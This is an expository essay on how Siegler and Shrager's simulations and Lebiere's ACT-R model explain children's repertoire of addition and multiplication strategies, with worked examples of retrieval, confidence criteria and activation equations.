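# How models of learning and memory produce a repertoire of strategies, in human arithmetic and in neural networks

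## Why a list of strategies leaves something to explain

Psychologists who study arithmetic call any way of getting an answer a *strategy*, whether or not the person chose it deliberately. People have several strategies even for very small sums. A child adding 2+4 may count on fingers, count up from one of the numbers, work from a neighbouring sum or remember the answer, and may do something different next time. A person's *repertoire* is the set of strategies they use on one kind of problem, together with how often they use each one. It changes with years of practice, from mostly counting in preschoolers to mostly remembering in adults. Since the 1980s, psychologists have written computer simulations of learning and memory to find out why a repertoire contains the strategies it does and why their frequencies change.

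Robert Siegler and Roberto Araya, in a chapter of Kail's *Advances in Child Development and Behavior* (2005), describe the main strategies of young children. On 2+4 they work like this:

| Strategy | What the child does | Counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | Counts out two fingers, counts out four more, then counts them all: "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6" | 12 |
| Shortcut sum | Counts once from one to the total: "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6" | 6 |
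| Min | Starts from the larger number and counts up: "5, 6" | 2 |
| Retrieval | Recalls 6 from memory | 0 |
| Decomposition | Turns the problem into an easier one: "2+4 is like 3+3, so it is 6" | 0 |

The two numbers in an addition problem are called addends. The min strategy is named for the smaller (minimum) addend, which determines how many counts the strategy takes.

### What the averages hid

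Counting takes time, so the last column of the table is also a rough prediction of how long a child will need. Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, turned this idea into a test. They gave 30 first graders 21 addition problems, none with a sum above five, and timed the answers. They then supposed that a child has a mental counter, which can start at any number and goes up by one at a time. The time for a problem is

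T = α + βx

where α is the time it takes to set the counter, β is the time for one step and x is the number of steps. For a problem m + n there are five ways to use such a counter. The child can start at zero and add both numbers (x = m + n), start at the first number (x = n), start at the second (x = m), start at the smaller (x = the larger) or start at the larger (x = the smaller). On 2+4 that makes 6, 4, 2, 4 and 2 steps. Starting at the larger number, which is the min strategy, fitted the children's average times best, with α at 3.26 seconds and β at 0.71 seconds.

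Suppes and Groen recognised that their equation holds for averages only if every child uses the same method on a given problem, and that they had no evidence of this. They also noted that a quite different model, in which children look the answer up in a memorised table, could make exactly the same predictions as the min model with suitably chosen scanning times.

Siegler (1988) recalled in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* that researchers had nevertheless widely accepted the min model for 15 years as a description of how first and second graders add, because many studies in Europe and North America had found that solution times rose in a straight line with the smaller addend. His 1987 study timed children in the usual way but also asked them how they had solved each problem. The average times again fit the model, but the children's reports contradicted it. Between them, the children described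 five approaches, and most described at least three. They reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials.

Siegler then sorted the times by reported strategy. On trials where children said they had counted up from the larger addend, the min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times, a better fit than for all trials combined. On trials where they reported something else, it always explained less than 40%.

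The min strategy can fit children's average times across all trials even though they use it on only about a third of them. An invented class shows one way this can happen. Its pupils never use the min strategy. They either recall an answer, which takes 2 seconds, or count from one, which takes 6. They recall on 90% of trials when the smaller addend is 1, on 70% when it is 2, on 50% when it is 3 and on 30% when it is 4. The average times are then 2.4, 3.2, 4.0 and 4.8 seconds, which form a straight line. Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that these pupils count up from the larger addend at 0.8 seconds a step. Real children also recall most often when both addends are small, so changes in the mix of strategies probably contribute to their average times too.

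The computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell had already warned against this kind of error. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), a commentary on a symposium of experimental psychology, he told experimenters to "never average over methods". He wrote that averaging may produce garbage or, worse, a regularity that no single person's behaviour shows.

Children's reports are imperfect evidence as well. In a later study, Siegler and his student Eric Jenkins could check the reports against video, and some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger addend. For the 1987 data, the best reason to trust the reports overall is the gap between 86% and 40%, which would be unlikely if children were making up their answers.

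### The facts a model has to reproduce

Separating the strategies replaced one simple result with several more complicated ones. A child who has just started first grade may meet the same problem several times and count from one the first time, count up from the larger addend the next, and remember the answer on another occasion. This variation doesn't fit the older picture of development, which Siegler (2003), in *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education*, likened to a staircase in which children count from one when they start school, switch to counting from the larger addend during first grade, and retrieve answers by third or fourth grade. Children do generally progress in that direction.

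Children also change strategies over short intervals. Siegler and Araya cite data that Siegler and Jeff Shrager published in 1984, in which roughly a third of children changed strategy when the same single-digit problem came back soon after. Learning alone does not explain these changes, because when one of the two strategies was more advanced, children used the less advanced one second almost half the time. Some variety also persists into adulthood. College students still count up or decompose on 10–30% of single-digit problems.

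The mix of strategies depends heavily on the problem. *Uncovering Latent Cognitive, Metacognitive, and Neural Bases of Problem-Solving Deficits in Children*, a study of children with and without dyscalculia (a lasting difficulty with arithmetic), used a statistical model to estimate which strategy a child used on each trial. Averaged over trials, the probability was about 47% for retrieval, 44% for counting and 10% for decomposition. Retrieval was the strategy on 55.5% of trials with sums up to 10, but on only 4.4% with sums of 11 or 12. Decomposition rose from 0.7% on the smallest problems to 33.7% on sums of 13 and 14.

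Children's choice of strategy depends on a problem's difficulty as well as its size. A textbook from Macmillan plots Siegler's 1986 data on 4- and 5-year-olds, who usually retrieved the answer to easy problems such as 2+2 and used visible methods such as counting from one on hard ones such as 4+3. The more errors children made on a problem, the more often they used a slower method. This is sensible, and very young children do it without being taught when to count.

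Kindergartners and first graders use the min strategy, counting up from the larger number, considerably more on 9+1 than on 5+5, and they count from one more often on 5+5. Yet the min strategy takes fewer steps than counting from one on both problems: one instead of ten on 9+1, and five instead of ten on 5+5. If only the number of steps mattered, a child who knew the min strategy would use it on both. Siegler's explanation is that young children find it harder to start counting from an arbitrary number than from one, so each step takes longer and goes wrong more often. Saving nine steps is worth that difficulty, but saving five may not be. Knowing every strategy in the table isn't enough to predict this, because the choice depends on how well a particular child carries out a particular strategy on a particular problem.

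A list of strategies also doesn't explain the order in which they appear. In *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2026) observed 207 Swiss children every six months from the age of four and a half to seven and a half. Children typically began with the sum strategy, showing both addends on their fingers and counting all of them. Next, they counted continuously through both addends, much like the shortcut sum. Later, they kept one addend in mind and tracked the other on their fingers, a family of methods that includes min.

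Children who used the intermediate strategy tended to perform poorly at addition. Krenger and colleagues suggest that these children have gained a new insight about numbers but lack the cognitive resources to use it fully. The association alone cannot show whether the strategy holds children back or whether struggling children use it more. If the strategy does hold them back, a model in which new strategies spread only because they immediately work better would have some difficulty explaining why children use it.

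Children's errors also suggest that the strategies are connected. A child who works out 8×4 by adding fours may add one too few or one too many, and get 28 or 36, or may slip in the adding and get 33. Siegler reports that children make these same kinds of error most often when they retrieve products from memory, and that adults make them under time pressure. This would be a strange coincidence if repeated addition and retrieval were unrelated. It seems more likely that mistakes made while adding stay in memory and are later retrieved as answers.

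### Enumeration and generative accounts

An *enumeration* explains a repertoire by describing each strategy in it, while a *generative account* gives a mechanism from which the repertoire follows. A generative account is much harder to give, because the mechanism has to produce the strategies children use, and preferably not methods they avoid, such as counting one addend twice. It also has to use each strategy as often as children do and match strategies to problems as they do, so that it treats 9+1 and 5+5 differently. Finally, it has to acquire the strategies in the same order as children and make the same mistakes.

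Part of this specification is standard in the field. Lemaire and Siegler's framework, which *Age-Related Differences in How Fear, Disgust, and Sadness Influence Strategic Aspects* summarises, distinguishes which strategies a person has available, how often they use each one, which one they select for a given problem, and how quickly and accurately they carry it out. A researcher can measure all four in a class of seven-year-olds and still not know what the results will be a year later, or why.

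Newell wanted more than a list of strategies because a list can always be extended. He held that predicting what people will do requires knowing their goals, the structure of the task and the fixed structure of their mental machinery. From these, one can work out the few methods open to them, and experiments can then settle which one they used. Without the fixed structure, somebody can always explain an old result by proposing another method, and the dispute never ends. The memorised table that Suppes and Groen mentioned is an example of such an extra method.

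Listing strategies is still useful. Siegler argued that the min model's proponents had the facts wrong, and he observed that a model of change can be no better than its description of the states it connects. Even a mechanism that reproduced the averaged times perfectly would have explained something children do not do. For a teacher who wants to know how a pupil got 7 for 2+4, a good list may be enough, but it helps less with a problem the pupil has not yet been given.

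### What the modeller writes in

Psychologists now use the term *cognitive architecture* for the kind of fixed structure Newell wanted, a set of memory, learning and control mechanisms that stays the same across models of many different tasks. Newell found that most theories of his day lacked an account of control, meaning whatever determines which mental operation comes next. The only model of control he knew of was the production system, a collection of if-then rules called *production rules*. Each rule fires when its condition matches the current goal and the contents of memory.

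The tutorial for ACT-R (2011), a widely used cognitive architecture, starts beginners off with a small model that counts from 2 to 4. A variation on it with two rules can solve 2+4 by the min strategy:

- **Step:** IF the goal is to add and the tally is below the smaller addend, THEN raise the total by one and the tally by one.
- **Stop:** IF the goal is to add and the tally equals the smaller addend, THEN state the total.

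The total starts at 4 and the tally at 0. Only Step matches, so it fires, raising the total to 5 and the tally to 1. Step fires again, raising them to 6 and 2. The tally now equals the smaller addend, so only Stop matches, and the answer is 6. The sequence comes from repeatedly matching the rules against a memory that each firing changes, without a separate instruction to take two steps.

The model could also have a third rule: IF the goal is to add and an answer can be retrieved from memory, THEN state that answer. On 2+4, this rule and Step may both match at the start. ACT-R allows only one rule to fire at a time, so a selection process has to pick between them. How often the model counts or retrieves an answer then depends on that process and on what practice has stored in memory, so the modeller no longer has to supply these frequencies.

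However, the modeller supplied the strategies. Rewriting the min strategy as Step and Stop makes it precise enough to run on a computer, but it is still an item on a list, and the example doesn't explain why a child would come to have those two rules. Artificial neural networks are programs that acquire their abilities by adjusting numerical weights to fit examples. Researchers who study them can likewise list the heuristics inside a trained network, meaning the simple input patterns that its parts detect and use to favour certain answers, or they can look for an account of training that explains why those heuristics develop.

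To see what a model of this kind explains, we need to separate what its builder wrote in by hand from what the model produced. Suppes and Groen wrote in five complete methods and estimated two durations from the data. Their models could not produce a mixture of methods, because each assumed a single method for everyone. Siegler wrote three strategies into his 1988 simulation, and the simulation produced the division of problems among them. He named the origin of new strategies as the most conspicuous gap.

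Modelers can write numbers into a model as well as strategies. The tutorial's counting model takes a tenth of a second of simulated time per count, about seven times faster than the first graders of 1967. Anyone who wants it to count at a child's pace has to set a slower speed by hand, and can't then present that pace as a result of the model.

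## Siegler and Shrager's model: strategy choice from the strength of remembered answers

Young children usually recall the answers to easy sums and count to solve hard ones. In 1984 Siegler and Shrager showed that this pattern can arise without children judging how hard a problem is before choosing a method. Their computer simulation of preschoolers' addition searches its memory for an answer to every problem and counts only when that fails. The search fails more often on hard problems, so the simulation counts more often on those.

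*A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025) rebuilds Siegler and Shrager's simulation as a neural network. It describes the original as having two strategies, recall and finger counting. Finger counting is the *backup strategy*, the slower method used when recall does not give an answer.

### From problem to answer

The simulation's memory links each problem to several possible answers, right and wrong. The problem 5+3, for example, has a link to 8 but also links to 6, 7 and 9. Each link has a strength, and the strengths for one problem make up its *distribution of associations*. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, and Geary and Wiley (1991), in *Cognitive Addition*, describe how the model gets from this distribution to an answer:

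1. It sets a *confidence criterion*, which is the strength a remembered answer must exceed before the simulation will state it. It also has a limit on how many times it may search memory.
2. It retrieves one of the possible answers. Stronger answers are more likely to come up.
3. If the strength of that answer exceeds the criterion, the simulation states it.
4. If not, it searches again, until it reaches the limit.
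5. At the limit it gives up on memory, counts, and states the result.
6. The link between the problem and the stated answer grows stronger, whether the answer was right or wrong and whichever strategy produced it.

The probability of retrieving a particular answer in step 2 is its share of the total strength:

P(answer) = strength of that answer ÷ sum of the strengths of all answers to the problem

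Siegler illustrates this with two problems. For 2+1, the link to 3 has a strength of .80 out of a total of 1.00 for all links, so a search of memory brings up 3 with a probability of 80%. This distribution is *peaked*, because most of the strength is on one answer. The distribution for 3+5 is *flat*, with its strength spread over several answers and none standing out.

To see why the difference matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that the criterion is .50 and the simulation may search twice. On 2+1, the probability that at least one search brings up 3 is 1 − .20², or 96%, so the simulation has to count in only 4% of trials. Suppose also that the strengths for 3+5 are .30 for 8, .20 each for 6 and 7, and .15 each for 5 and 9. None exceeds .50, so the simulation always ends up counting, however many searches it may make.

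The choice also depends on the criterion. With the same invented strengths for 3+5, the answer 8 would meet a criterion of .25, and two searches would retrieve it 51% of the time. If the criterion were .18, the answers 6 and 7 would also meet it. A single search would produce an answer 70% of the time, but four in seven of those answers would be wrong.

Children seem to differ in how strong a remembered answer must be before they state it. *Individual Differences in Addition Strategy Choice* (Rhodes, Lukowski and colleagues, 2018) describes two of the groups Siegler identified among schoolchildren. "Perfectionists" often count to check an answer they have remembered, while "not-so-good students" state any answer that comes to mind. In the model's terms, perfectionists have a high criterion and not-so-good students have a low one. Two children with identical memories could therefore have quite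 different repertoires.

Geary and Wiley used the same idea to predict that if older adults were more cautious than younger ones, they would either use backup strategies more or take longer to retrieve answers, and would make fewer retrieval errors in both cases. When Geary and Wiley compared 60 students with 60 people aged 60 to 82, the older group had the more mature mix of strategies, the opposite of what extra counting would produce. The groups also did not differ reliably in how fast they retrieved facts. The older adults were slower overall, probably because they took longer to read the digits and say the answer.

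### Seven trials of 2+3

A short run shows how retrieval takes over from counting. A correct answer gains .10 in strength and a wrong one .05, the criterion is .30, and the limit is two searches. These numbers are illustrative, except for the two-to-one ratio between the gains, which the 1984 simulation used, according to Davies's (1999) summary of a dissertation on arithmetic by Christian Lebiere.

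Siegler and Shrager started their simulation with a bias towards wrong answers, to represent the counting that preschoolers have already practised. A child who hears "2+3" may say 3 because it comes after 2, or 4 because it comes after 3.

| Trial | Strength of 3 | Strength of 4 | Strength of 5 | Strength of 6 | Chance that retrieval gives an answer | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
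| 1 | .10 | .15 | .05 | .05 | 0% | Counts and gets 5 |
| 2 | .10 | .15 | .15 | .05 | 0% | Miscounts and gets 6 |
| 3 | .10 | .15 | .15 | .10 | 0% | Counts and gets 5 |
| 4 | .10 | .15 | .25 | .10 | 0% | Counts and gets 5 |
| 5 | .10 | .15 | .35 | .10 | 75% | Retrieves 4 (too weak), then 5, and states 5 |
| 6 | .10 | .15 | .45 | .10 | 81% | Retrieves 4, then 3 (both too weak), counts and gets 5 |
| 7 | .10 | .15 | .55 | .10 | 85% | Retrieves 5 and states it |

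On the first four trials no answer is strong enough to state, so the simulation counts. By trial 5 the correct answer has passed the criterion. It has half of the total strength, .35 out of .70, so there is a 50% chance of finding it in one search and a 75% chance in two. From then on, retrieval strengthens the answer, as counting does. Ten more correct answers would raise the chance of successful retrieval to 97%.

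The wrong answers never lose strength in this run. The link to 4 still has a strength of .15 on trial 7, but its share of the total has fallen from 43% to 17% because the link to 5 has grown. The jump from 0% to 75% is sudden because the criterion is the same on every trial. If the criterion varied, retrieval would sometimes succeed earlier and sometimes fail later, so the change would be more gradual.

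A high criterion also keeps the simulation from reinforcing its early guesses. If the criterion were .12 instead of .30, the answer 4 would be strong enough to state on trial 1. Two searches would have a 67% chance of finding it, and stating it would strengthen it and make it more likely to come up again. With the higher criterion, the simulation has to count while its memory is unreliable, and counting usually gives it better answers to remember.

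On trial 6 the simulation counts even though it retrieved the answer on trial 5. It has forgotten nothing, and retrieval has actually become more likely. Two searches simply happened to bring up weak answers. This offers an explanation for the short-term changes in children's strategies, including the changes back to a less advanced strategy. If a child retrieves the answer to a problem with probability p each time, the probability of a different strategy on the second occasion is

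2p(1 − p)

and half of those changes go from retrieval to counting. With p at about .8, the child changes strategy roughly a third of the time, which is close to what Siegler and Shrager observed. That's only a rough check, because real children and problems have many different values of p, but it shows that frequent changes in both directions are what a mechanism of this kind should produce.

### Giving strategies their own strengths

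The 1984 simulation could choose between remembering and counting, but not between two kinds of counting. Strategies differ in accuracy, time, memory demands and the range of problems they suit, according to a passage from the 1984 chapter quoted by LearnLab, an American centre for research on learning. But the simulation stored strengths only for answers, so it kept no record of how well a strategy had worked.

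Siegler's 1988 simulation adds a record of how fast and how accurate each strategy was each time it was used. Its three strategies are retrieval, the min strategy and counting from one. From the record, it calculates each strategy's strength on the current problem by combining a global value (how well the strategy has done on all problems) with a local value (how well it has done on this one). On a new problem, only the global value counts. Siegler and Shipley developed this approach into the *Adaptive Strategy Choice Model*, published in 1995.

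Choosing a strategy now works in the same way as retrieving an answer:

P(strategy) = strength of that strategy ÷ sum of the strengths of all strategies

If the simulation chooses a counting strategy, it carries out the strategy and states the result. If it chooses retrieval, it retrieves an answer and compares the answer's strength with the confidence criterion, as before. When the answer is too weak, the simulation chooses again among all three strategies, including retrieval. It doesn't need a separate limit on searching, because it is unlikely to keep choosing retrieval. If retrieval has 40% of the total strength, for example, the simulation will choose it three times in a row only 6% of the time.

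Geary and Wiley describe another revision, which Siegler and Jenkins proposed in 1989. In this version, a problem such as 6+9 activates both the answer 15 and the procedure for counting, and the person uses whichever is more active. A person can therefore count without first trying and failing to retrieve the answer. Each correct count raises the activation of 15 the next time the problem appears, until the answer is regularly more active than the counting procedure.

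#### Why 9+1 and 5+5 come out differently

The 1988 simulation reproduces children's tendency to use the min strategy (counting up from the larger number) more often on 9+1 and to count from one more often on 5+5. Siegler built in the assumption that each count takes longer and produces more errors when counting does not start from one. The tendency then follows from the simulation's records of each strategy's speed and accuracy.

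Suppose that each count takes 1 second and goes wrong 2% of the time when a child counts from one, but takes 2.5 seconds and goes wrong 6% of the time when the child counts up from a larger number. These figures are invented, and they give the following results:

| Problem | Strategy | Counts | Time | Chance of a correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9+1 | Counting from one | 10 | 10 seconds | 82% |
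| 9+1 | Min | 1 | 2.5 seconds | 94% |
| 5+5 | Counting from one | 10 | 10 seconds | 82% |
| 5+5 | Min | 5 | 12.5 seconds | 73% |

The min strategy is faster and more accurate on 9+1, but slower and less accurate on 5+5. With these figures, it would also do better on 7+3 but lose its advantage at 6+4. With practice, the simulation's local values come to reflect these differences, and it uses each strategy most on the problems where that strategy works best.

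The min strategy works better on most problems, so its global value is high, and a simulation that had never been given 5+5 would tend to try it there. It would have to learn from experience that counting from one works better on 5+5. Counting from one then becomes the most frequent strategy on such problems, until the correct answer is strong enough for retrieval to become more frequent.

#### Novelty points

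A new strategy has no record, so it has little or no strength and the simulation would hardly ever choose it. Siegler therefore gave new strategies *novelty points*, a temporary addition to their strength. Suppose that counting from one has a strength of .50, retrieval has .30 and the min strategy is new. The simulation would never choose the min strategy without novelty points, but would choose it 20% of the time if it had .20 of them. The points gradually disappear as the strategy builds up a record.

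Siegler had a psychological reason for novelty points as well as a practical one, citing Piaget's view that people are often interested in exercising abilities they have just acquired. Still, the modeller adds the points because the simulation would not work properly without them. The intermediate finger counting in Krenger and colleagues' study may be a strategy that works badly. Because novelty points fade, they could explain why a child tries such a strategy, but not why the child would keep using it.

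### What the simulations reproduced

The 1988 simulation matches strategies to problems much as children do. It retrieves answers most often when both addends are small, and it counts from one mainly when both are large. It uses the min strategy most when the smaller addend is very small and the other much larger. Siegler had found the same pattern for the min strategy in kindergartners, first graders and second graders.

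The simulations also explain why some problems are harder than others. Uittenhove and colleagues note that in the 1984 model, children have more chances to learn the answers to problems they meet more often, and they make more mistakes when they count with large numbers. Small sums therefore develop peaked distributions first, and the simulation moves towards retrieving their answers. Uittenhove and colleagues doubt that adults retrieve the answers to the very smallest sums, and suspect that people count so quickly on these that they mistake counting for remembering.

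Counting mistakes have a lasting effect because the simulation stores whatever answer it states. Each mistake strengthens a wrong answer instead of the right one, so a problem that is difficult to count becomes difficult to remember. This also explains why children who retrieve a product make the same errors as children who work it out by repeated addition. Siegler reports that when third and fourth graders used repeated addition on a multiplication problem, their accuracy was highly correlated with their accuracy when they retrieved the answer. He found the same relation in addition and subtraction. The correlation alone would not establish that errors in repeated addition cause errors in retrieval, because something else, such as the size of the numbers, could make a problem difficult in both ways. The match between particular errors is better evidence, because size alone would not explain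 why a child remembers 28 or 36 for 8×4.

#### Recovery from a bad start

A simulation that stores its wrong answers could in principle keep repeating early errors. Siegler's multiplication simulation got 8×9 wrong on eight of its first ten attempts, but by the end of the learning phase it gave the correct answer on 99% of trials. It recovered because the backup strategies had produced 72 more often than any other single answer, so 72 eventually became the strongest stored answer.

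This can work even when most answers are wrong. Suppose that repeated addition gives the correct answer, 72, on 40% of trials and each of six wrong answers on 10%. Then 72 comes up four times as often as any one wrong answer. If correct answers also gain twice as much strength each time, the strength of 72 grows eight times as fast as that of any wrong answer.

By the same reasoning, recovery depends on the errors being scattered or on somebody correcting them. A child who misunderstands the min strategy may count the starting number as the first step, and so solve 5+3 by saying "5, 6, 7". Because this child gets 7 every time, practice would build a strong peak on the wrong answer, and the model predicts that the child would later remember 7.

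#### Backup strategies that bring about their own disuse

The simulation stops counting sooner when it counts more accurately. In the run above, the answer 5 passes the criterion after three correct counts. A child who never miscounts reaches that point in three trials, and retrieval then has a 79% chance of success. A child who miscounts half the time needs six trials on average. By then three wrong answers have added .15 to the total strength of the competing answers, and retrieval has only a 68% chance of success.

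In the simulations, improving a child's counting leads to more retrieval, because accurate counting produces a peaked distribution, which makes retrieval the fastest strategy. Siegler calls this effect somewhat ironic, and it is the least obvious result of the simulations. If a strategy simply became more popular the better it worked, better counting would lead to more counting. In the model, making a child stop counting too early would remove the main source of correct answers to remember.

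Children's behaviour is consistent with this mechanism. Children who carry out backup strategies more accurately when adding, subtracting or identifying words also retrieve correct answers more often. A child who is good at arithmetic for other reasons might well do better at both, so these correlations alone do not confirm the mechanism.

The model's learning mechanism is not specific to numbers, so it is useful to include word identification, where sounding out corresponds to counting in addition. Macmillan's *Acquisition of Academic Skills* describes first graders who usually recall the pronunciation of an easy word such as "in" but often sound out a hard one such as "parade". The more errors children make on a word, the more often they use a visible or audible strategy to read it.

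Rhodes and colleagues later tested the broader claim that performance depends on both the problem and the person. They gave 30 addition problems to 376 adolescents and used a statistical model that allowed both to vary. Both mattered, and the adolescents who still relied on immature counting strategies also struggled with mathematics more generally. This supports the general assumptions of Siegler and Shrager's model, but many other theories also predict that problems and people differ, so it is a weaker test than the 9+1 and 5+5 comparison or the errors on 8×4.

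### What the modellers supplied

Siegler and Shrager wrote the finger-counting procedure into the 1984 simulation by hand, along with the initial bias from counting and the rule that correct answers gain twice as much strength as incorrect ones. Which problems it solved by counting, and when it stopped counting on them, came from running the simulation and were not programmed in.

Siegler had to build more into the 1988 version: two counting strategies, the greater difficulty of counting up from a larger number, and the novelty points. The preference for counting from one on 5+5 is therefore only partly a result of the model. However, he took the extra difficulty from separate research on counting, and he did not need a rule about 5+5 or a list of problems that suit each strategy.

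According to Davies, Lebiere's dissertation criticised simulating findings in arithmetic one at a time, because each simulation needs its own assumptions about what a person already knows and lets the modeller adjust the parameters again. A simulation of preschoolers could fit well with one set of parameter values while a simulation of adults needed another.

Practice cannot add a strategy to the model's repertoire, because the learning mechanism only changes the strengths of answers and strategies. If Siegler had left out the min strategy, which counts up from the larger number, the simulation could have practised 9+1 indefinitely without ever starting a count at nine. It would have gone from counting all the way to ten to retrieving 10 from memory. In their 1998 model, *SCADS*, Shrager and Siegler added an operation that builds new strategies.

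## The ACT-R model of a lifetime of arithmetic

Siegler and his colleagues modelled preschoolers' addition and older children's multiplication in separate simulations. In his 1998 dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Christian Lebiere modelled both in one simulation, which covered 20 simulated years of practice with the same parameter values throughout. He built it in the cognitive architecture ACT-R and also described it in a book with John Anderson, who had led ACT-R's development. *The dynamics of cognition* (Lebiere, 1999) gives a shorter account.

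In Siegler and Shrager's simulation, a link gains a fixed amount of strength each time the child states an answer. ACT-R's memories also fade with time, and its equations for strengthening and fading come from research on memory in general. Lebiere argued that the main findings about human arithmetic follow from these equations when the model practises each problem about as often as children do. If so, a person counts to solve one problem and remembers the answer to another largely because of how often each has come up.

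### How a calculation becomes a memory

ACT-R stores each fact as a *chunk*, a small record with labelled slots. The chunk for 2+3=5 has slots for the first number, the operator, the second number and the result. A new problem has the same format with the result slot empty, and it serves as the model's current goal. On 4+3 the model works like this:

1. It sets up a goal that contains 4, + and 3.
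2. A retrieval rule searches memory for a chunk that matches the filled slots.
3. If a chunk is active enough, the model copies its result into the goal.
4. If none is, counting rules carry out the min strategy: 5, 6, 7.
5. The model gives the answer and closes the goal. The finished goal, 4+3=7, becomes a new chunk. If memory already holds that chunk, the chunk gains another use.

A single calculation creates the chunk, but the model may fail to retrieve it next time. It then has to count again, perhaps many times, before retrieval becomes reliable. Gordon Logan's 1988 instance theory describes a similar change from calculating to remembering.

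Multiplication follows the same cycle, with repeated addition as the backup strategy. To work out 3×8, the model adds eights, and it can retrieve the sums from its addition facts. Counting also relies on memory, because each step requires a fact such as "5 comes after 4", so the model can make a memory error while counting.

A child can also get a chunk by reading it in an addition table. Anderson and Schunn (2000), in *Implications of the ACT-R Learning Theory*, compare this with working the answer out. Reading is quicker and avoids miscalculation, while working the answer out gives the child practice in a method to use when memory fails. In ACT-R, a fact is no easier to remember merely because the child worked it out.

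### The equations

A chunk's *activation* is a number that determines how likely the model is to retrieve the chunk, and how quickly. The official definition of ACT-R is scattered over many articles and books, and the equations vary somewhat between them (Whitehill, 2013, *Understanding ACT-R*). *Strategy Selection in Mental Arithmetic Problem Solving* (Mckenzie-Kerr, 2007) gives the activation equations that Lebiere used.

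*Base-level activation* depends on how often and how recently the model has used a chunk:

Bᵢ = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Bᵢ is the base-level activation of chunk i, n is the number of past uses, and t₁ to tₙ are the times since each use. The decay rate d sets how quickly the effect of a use fades, and modellers nearly always set it to .5. If a child used a fact 1, 4 and 16 days ago, the three uses contribute 1, .5 and .25, so Bᵢ is ln 1.75, or .56. If the child used it only once, 16 days ago, Bᵢ is ln .25, or −1.39. Anderson and Schunn explain that the formula also describes the log odds that a person will need a piece of information, given when they needed it before, so on this view memory keeps available what is likely to be useful.

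The numbers in the problem make related facts more active, an effect that ACT-R modellers call *spreading activation*:

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼᵢ

Aᵢ is the chunk's total activation. The sum runs over the elements j of the current problem, such as 3 and 4. Wⱼ is the share of attention that element j receives, and Sⱼᵢ is the strength of the association from that element to chunk i. The shares add up to 1, so if the model attends equally to two numbers, each has a W of .5.

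ACT-R can also retrieve a chunk that matches the problem only partly, but it then subtracts a *mismatch penalty*:

Mᵢ = Aᵢ − pDᵢ

Mᵢ is the match score, Dᵢ is the total difference between the chunk and the problem, and p sets how heavily differences count. In *Explaining Mistakes in Single Digit Multiplication*, Buwalda, Borst and colleagues (2016) adapt Lebiere's measure and define the difference between two numbers as one minus the ratio of the smaller to the larger. The difference is .20 between 4 and 5, and .78 between 2 and 9.

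The model adds random noise to the scores on every attempt, so the best match does not always win. The probability of retrieving chunk i in competition with others is

P(i) = e^(Mᵢ/v) ÷ Σₖ e^(Mₖ/v)

where k runs over all the competing chunks and v is √2 times the noise parameter s. Suppose that s is .25, p is 5 and the problem is 3×5. The chunk 3×4=12 differs from it by .20 and so loses 1 point. If the two facts are equally active and no others compete, the model retrieves 12 about 6% of the time. If extra practice has made 3×4=12 more active by half a point, the figure is about 20%. Practising an easy fact can thus produce errors on a harder neighbour.

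The retrieved chunk must also reach a threshold, τ. For a single chunk that matches exactly, the probability of success is

P(retrieval) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

This is 50% when activation equals the threshold. The time a retrieval takes is

T = Fe^(−A)

where F is a constant in seconds. Anderson and Schunn's versions of these two equations also include the strength of the production rule that does the retrieving.

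A threshold τ on activation is equivalent to a time limit of Fe^(−τ), because a chunk with activation below τ would take longer than that to retrieve. *Error Modeling in the ACT-R Production System* (Lebière, Anderson and Reder, 1994) had used such a limit to explain why people leave out answers when they solve simple algebra problems while remembering a string of digits.

If retrieval fails, ACT-R ranks the available calculation methods by *expected gain*:

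E = PG − C

P is the proportion of past attempts on which the method succeeded, and C is the average time it took. G is the value of the goal, measured as the time the model will spend on it. With G at 20 seconds, a method that succeeds 90% of the time and takes 4 seconds has an expected gain of 14. A method that succeeds 95% of the time but takes 8 seconds has an expected gain of 11, so the model would usually try the faster one first.

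### Remembering 2+1 and counting on 9+8

Lebiere's simulation solved about 2,000 additions a year and met 0+0 four times as often as 9+9. If frequency falls evenly as the sum rises, 2+1 comes up about 28 times a year and 9+8 a little over 9 times. When practice is evenly spaced and d is .5, the base-level equation is approximately

B ≈ ln(2n ÷ √L)

where L is the time since the first use. With L in days, B after one year is 1.08 for 2+1 and −.02 for 9+8. (Measuring time in seconds would lower every value by the same amount, and the threshold would move with it.)

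Suppose that spreading activation adds 1 to each, the threshold is 1.5 and s is .25. The first two of these values are invented. If every calculation is correct, the chances of retrieval are as follows:

| Practice | Activation of 2+1=3 | Chance of retrieval | Activation of 9+8=17 | Chance of retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2.08 | 91% | .98 | 11% |
| 4 years | 2.77 | 99% | 1.67 | 66% |
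| 9 years | 3.17 | Over 99% | 2.08 | 91% |

After a year, the simulated pupil uses counting on 9% of trials with 2+1 and 89% of trials with 9+8, although the model has no rule for counting when problems are large. The difference arises because 9+8 comes up a third as often as 2+1. Activation depends on the number of uses divided by the square root of the time, so 9+8 needs nine times as long, or nine years, to reach the level that 2+1 reached in one.

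The same activations also determine retrieval times. If F is 4 seconds, then after four years the model takes .25 seconds to retrieve 2+1 and .75 seconds to retrieve 9+8. After nine years it takes .17 and .50 seconds. Both times fall by a third, so the gap between them shrinks from .50 to .33 seconds. At one year, retrieving 9+8 would typically take 1.5 seconds, but the threshold ends the attempt after .89 seconds and the model counts instead.

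### Twenty years in an hour and a half

The lifetime simulation also solved about 2,000 multiplications a year, bringing the total to 80,000 problems, or about one every two hours, day and night. According to Davies, the simulation took about an hour and a half to run on a computer of the time.

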